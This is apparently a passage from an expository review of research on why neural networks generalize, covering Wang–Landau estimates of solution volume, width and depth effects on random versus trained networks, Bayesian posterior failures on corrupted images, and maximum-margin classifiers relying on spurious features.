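### Larger training sets narrow the gap in accuracy

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates the share of good solutions without relying on unguided random sampling, which allowed experiments with 600 training images and ten classes. Its networks have about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The paper uses the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

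The algorithm walks through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It moves from the old network to the new one with probability

min(1, g(old) / g(new)),

where g is the current estimate for each network's combination of accuracies. Every visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the next visit less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are approximately proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

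For the smallest architecture on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Most common accuracy among networks that fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

With full batches, the advantage of training falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5. Across three architectures and two datasets, Pakman and colleagues find that the gap is always smaller with 600 images than with 30. They conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the amount of data grows.

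This conclusion depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points, because that gap has to shrink if both accuracies approach 100 percent. In the table, the error of a typical random network is 1.7 times that of full-batch training at 30 images and 2.2 times at 600. With more data, this ratio grows for all three architectures on MNIST but shrinks for all three on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. These results show that more data make random interpolating networks much better, but not that random draws are catching up with training in general.

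The trained networks also used Adam with a special method for binary weights, so the results may differ for ordinary networks. The comparison uses typical single networks from the posterior, and a vote among them could be more accurate, as it can be when every network has memorised different noisy labels.

Pakman and colleagues describe a different result from Yang and others (2026), who applied simulation methods from molecular dynamics to larger training sets. In many of the models studied, the most common solutions with low training loss predicted at least as well as those found by carefully optimised SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

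A solution with a large volume doesn't necessarily predict well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats the solutions found with a small training set as examples, suggesting that they have the largest volume for that set. Adding data changes which solutions have a large volume.

### Width and depth have different effects

Peleg and Hein compared how SGD and random draws respond to changes in a network's width and depth. If both respond in the same way, the architecture can explain the effect. If only SGD improves, the optimizer must play a part.

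Widening the networks improved the accuracy of SGD but left the accuracy of random draws about the same. The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed constant. Chiang and others had found that random networks improve with width, but they compared only networks with similar losses, after dividing the scores by the product of the layers' norms. Peleg and Hein used a different normalisation and found the opposite trend among networks with similar losses. Average accuracy is better evidence because it needs no normalisation.

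Randomly drawn networks performed worse as depth increased, while networks trained with SGD performed worse or the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks are known to predict well with enough data.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove results for a simpler problem, recovering a low-rank matrix from a few known weighted sums of its entries. Their model is a product of weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them, and they measure error only on combinations of entries that the training data do not determine.

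They prove that, as width grows, random draws that fit the data become no better than random draws that ignore the data. The case of two matrices multiplied without a nonlinear function shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden units, so in a very wide network the entries are approximately independent Gaussian variables. The problem is then linear regression with a Gaussian prior, where the null-space part of a posterior draw keeps its prior distribution. The prior no longer favours low rank, so the observed sums give no information about the rest of the matrix. Gradient descent from small random weights can still find a good low-rank solution, so it is provably better than random draws in this case.

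Depth has the opposite effect. For Gaussian weights with no nonlinear activation and the product rescaled to a fixed norm, Alexander and colleagues prove that the error of random draws falls to zero as depth grows. The likely reason is that a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. For two-by-two Gaussian matrices, each factor typically doubles the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller one, so after 20 factors the ratio is about a million. A deep prior therefore strongly favours low rank, which helps because the true matrix has low rank.

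| Study | Random draws in wider networks | Trained wider networks | Random draws in deeper networks | Trained deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Better | Worse | Same or worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Remain good | Better | Remain good |
| Pakman and colleagues | Better in 5 of 6 cases | Better | Mixed | Worse |

Trained networks predict well at large widths in all three studies, but the studies disagree about every other effect. The effect of depth on random draws probably depends on how well the prior suits the problem, because a prior that favours low rank helps recover a low-rank matrix but may not help separate two digits.

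### A sampled posterior can fail on corrupted images

The experiments so far used test images from the same source as the training images, but Izmailov and colleagues studied what happens when the test images change. They sampled the posterior of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameters as the position of a moving particle and uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose distant moves. An accept-or-reject step keeps the samples distributed according to the posterior. For comparison, they trained networks with SGD and a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which corresponds to the same Gaussian prior.

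For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the posterior average beat ordinary training by more than 5 percentage points on normal test images. On the most heavily pixelated images, it scored 44 percent against 69 percent. A fully connected network trained on MNIST showed a similar pattern:

| Corruption of the test images | Ordinary training with a penalty | Sampled posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 98.2% |
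| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

According to Izmailov and colleagues, the main cause is that weights with no effect on the fit keep their prior distribution, as they do for the black corner pixels of MNIST. The penalty sets these weights to zero. The same holds for any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so there it holds for directions in which the patches don't vary.

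Random weights need not harm a linear model's average prediction, because they average to zero. In a ReLU unit, however, they can shift the average output, because ReLU removes negative values but keeps positive ones. Suppose a unit's input is zero except for one unexpected pixel of brightness 1, whose weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's average output is then 0.40 instead of 0. Later layers were not trained on inputs with this shift.

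Two checks support the explanation. In directions where the training images hardly vary, the sampled weights had almost exactly the prior distribution, while the weights from ordinary training were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions with the least variance reduced the accuracy of the sampled posterior but hardly affected that of ordinary training. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variance.

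A better prior reduces the problem. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first-layer weights a prior covariance of

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. The prior then has little spread in directions where the inputs don't vary. It depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised the posterior's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. It hardly helped with changes in brightness, which shift the average value of the pixels. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to zero, improved those results.

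### The credit belongs to small weights

These results do not show that gradient descent is robust by itself. Without a penalty, it leaves a weight whose pixel is always zero at its random starting value, so that weight is as random as in a posterior draw.

The outcome depends on the size of that value. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image and noise raises each of them to a brightness of 0.5 at test time. If their weights have a standard deviation of 1, each hidden unit receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 5. For images with 784 pixels, a common rule for starting weights gives a standard deviation of √(2/784), or about 0.05, which reduces the standard deviation of the extra input to about 0.25.

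Izmailov and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation on MNIST. SGD without a penalty was still competitive under most corruptions because the weights started small. A penalty did help with some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise. They then drew the starting weights uniformly from −b to b, for values of b between 0.001 and 1, and trained without a penalty. Smaller values of b gave better accuracy on most corruptions.

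Averaging isn't the problem either, because an ensemble of ten networks, each trained with a penalty, was more accurate than the sampled posterior on most corruptions. The ensemble's members differ in many ways, but all have small weights in the directions that the training data leave undetermined. Posterior samples can also have small weights there if the prior is narrow in those directions.

A narrow prior isn't always the right choice. If corner pixels carry information in the new images, a network with those weights set to zero ignores it, and its output doesn't show this. Keeping the prior's spread over those weights represents the uncertainty about them, even when the average prediction is bad.

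### Did the sampler cover the posterior?

The sampled networks may not have represented the true posterior. In their own experiments, Izmailov and colleagues ran one chain of 100 iterations and discarded the first 10. A network's posterior can have many separate regions of high probability, and a single short chain may miss most of them.

The main effect would remain even if this objection were correct. Unused weights provably keep their prior distribution under the exact posterior, so a perfect sampler would also draw them from the prior. The observed weights agreed with this result in the directions where it could be checked. Visiting more regions of the posterior would not make these weights smaller, because an unused weight has the same posterior distribution in every region.

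The exact accuracies are less certain. An average over 90 independent samples has a standard error of about 11 percent of the spread of individual predictions, and more if successive samples are correlated. The spread is wide on corrupted images, so some of the lost accuracy could come from having too few samples. The 44 percent figure is therefore evidence that the failure is large, but not a precise measurement of the exact posterior's accuracy.

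Izmailov and colleagues also tried a "cold" posterior with a temperature of 0.01, which concentrates the distribution around its most probable parameters. For a Gaussian, this reduces the standard deviation tenfold. The cold posterior improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but reduced it on images with changed brightness or an added stripe, and the average improvement on MNIST was not significant. It should have helped with most corruptions if unused weights were the whole explanation. Unused weights therefore explain the failures under noise better than they explain the failures across all corruptions.

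The posterior also did better under some distribution shifts. The group tested CIFAR-10-trained networks on STL-10, another collection of natural images, and the sampled posterior beat a single trained network but not the ensemble.

### A wide margin can depend on a spurious feature

Small weights protect a classifier only in directions where the training inputs don't vary. A feature that varies with the label in training gets weight even if the relationship is a coincidence. Izmailov and colleagues cite Nagarajan and others (2021) on how maximum-margin classifiers can fail on shifted inputs because they rely on such spurious features.

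Maximizing the margin can favor a spurious feature, as the training input (1, 2) with label +1 shows. Suppose the first feature always has the sign of the label, while the second does so only in the training data. The classifier with weights (1, 0) would be right on all new inputs. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), which gives the spurious feature twice the weight because it is larger. If the second feature reverses sign, the new input (1, −2) gets a score of 1 − 4 = −3, and the maximum-margin classifier gets it wrong.

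A few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to correct this. Suppose a very large number of training examples have the first two features (1, 2), a few exceptions have (1, −2), and all have the label +1. Every example also has many other coordinates that are perpendicular to those of all other examples, so the model can memorise it. If the squared length of these extra coordinates is 16, the formula for maximum-margin classifiers with memorising tails gives:

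| Exceptions in the training data | Weights on the two features | Score on a new input (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.40) | −0.60 |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.25) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.56, 0.22) | +0.11 |

The classifier labels all the training data correctly, but it does so for the one exception by memorising it. It still mislabels new inputs of the same kind. The weights (1, 0) would fit every example without memorising any, but they have a larger norm than the solution that relies partly on the spurious feature.

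Posterior weighting with a uniform prior makes the same mistake when there are no exceptions. For the single training input (1, 2), about 70 percent of the classifiers in the version space mislabel (1, −2), so the posterior vote is wrong. The other 30 percent label it correctly, and this disagreement indicates uncertainty, which the maximum-margin classifier does not provide.
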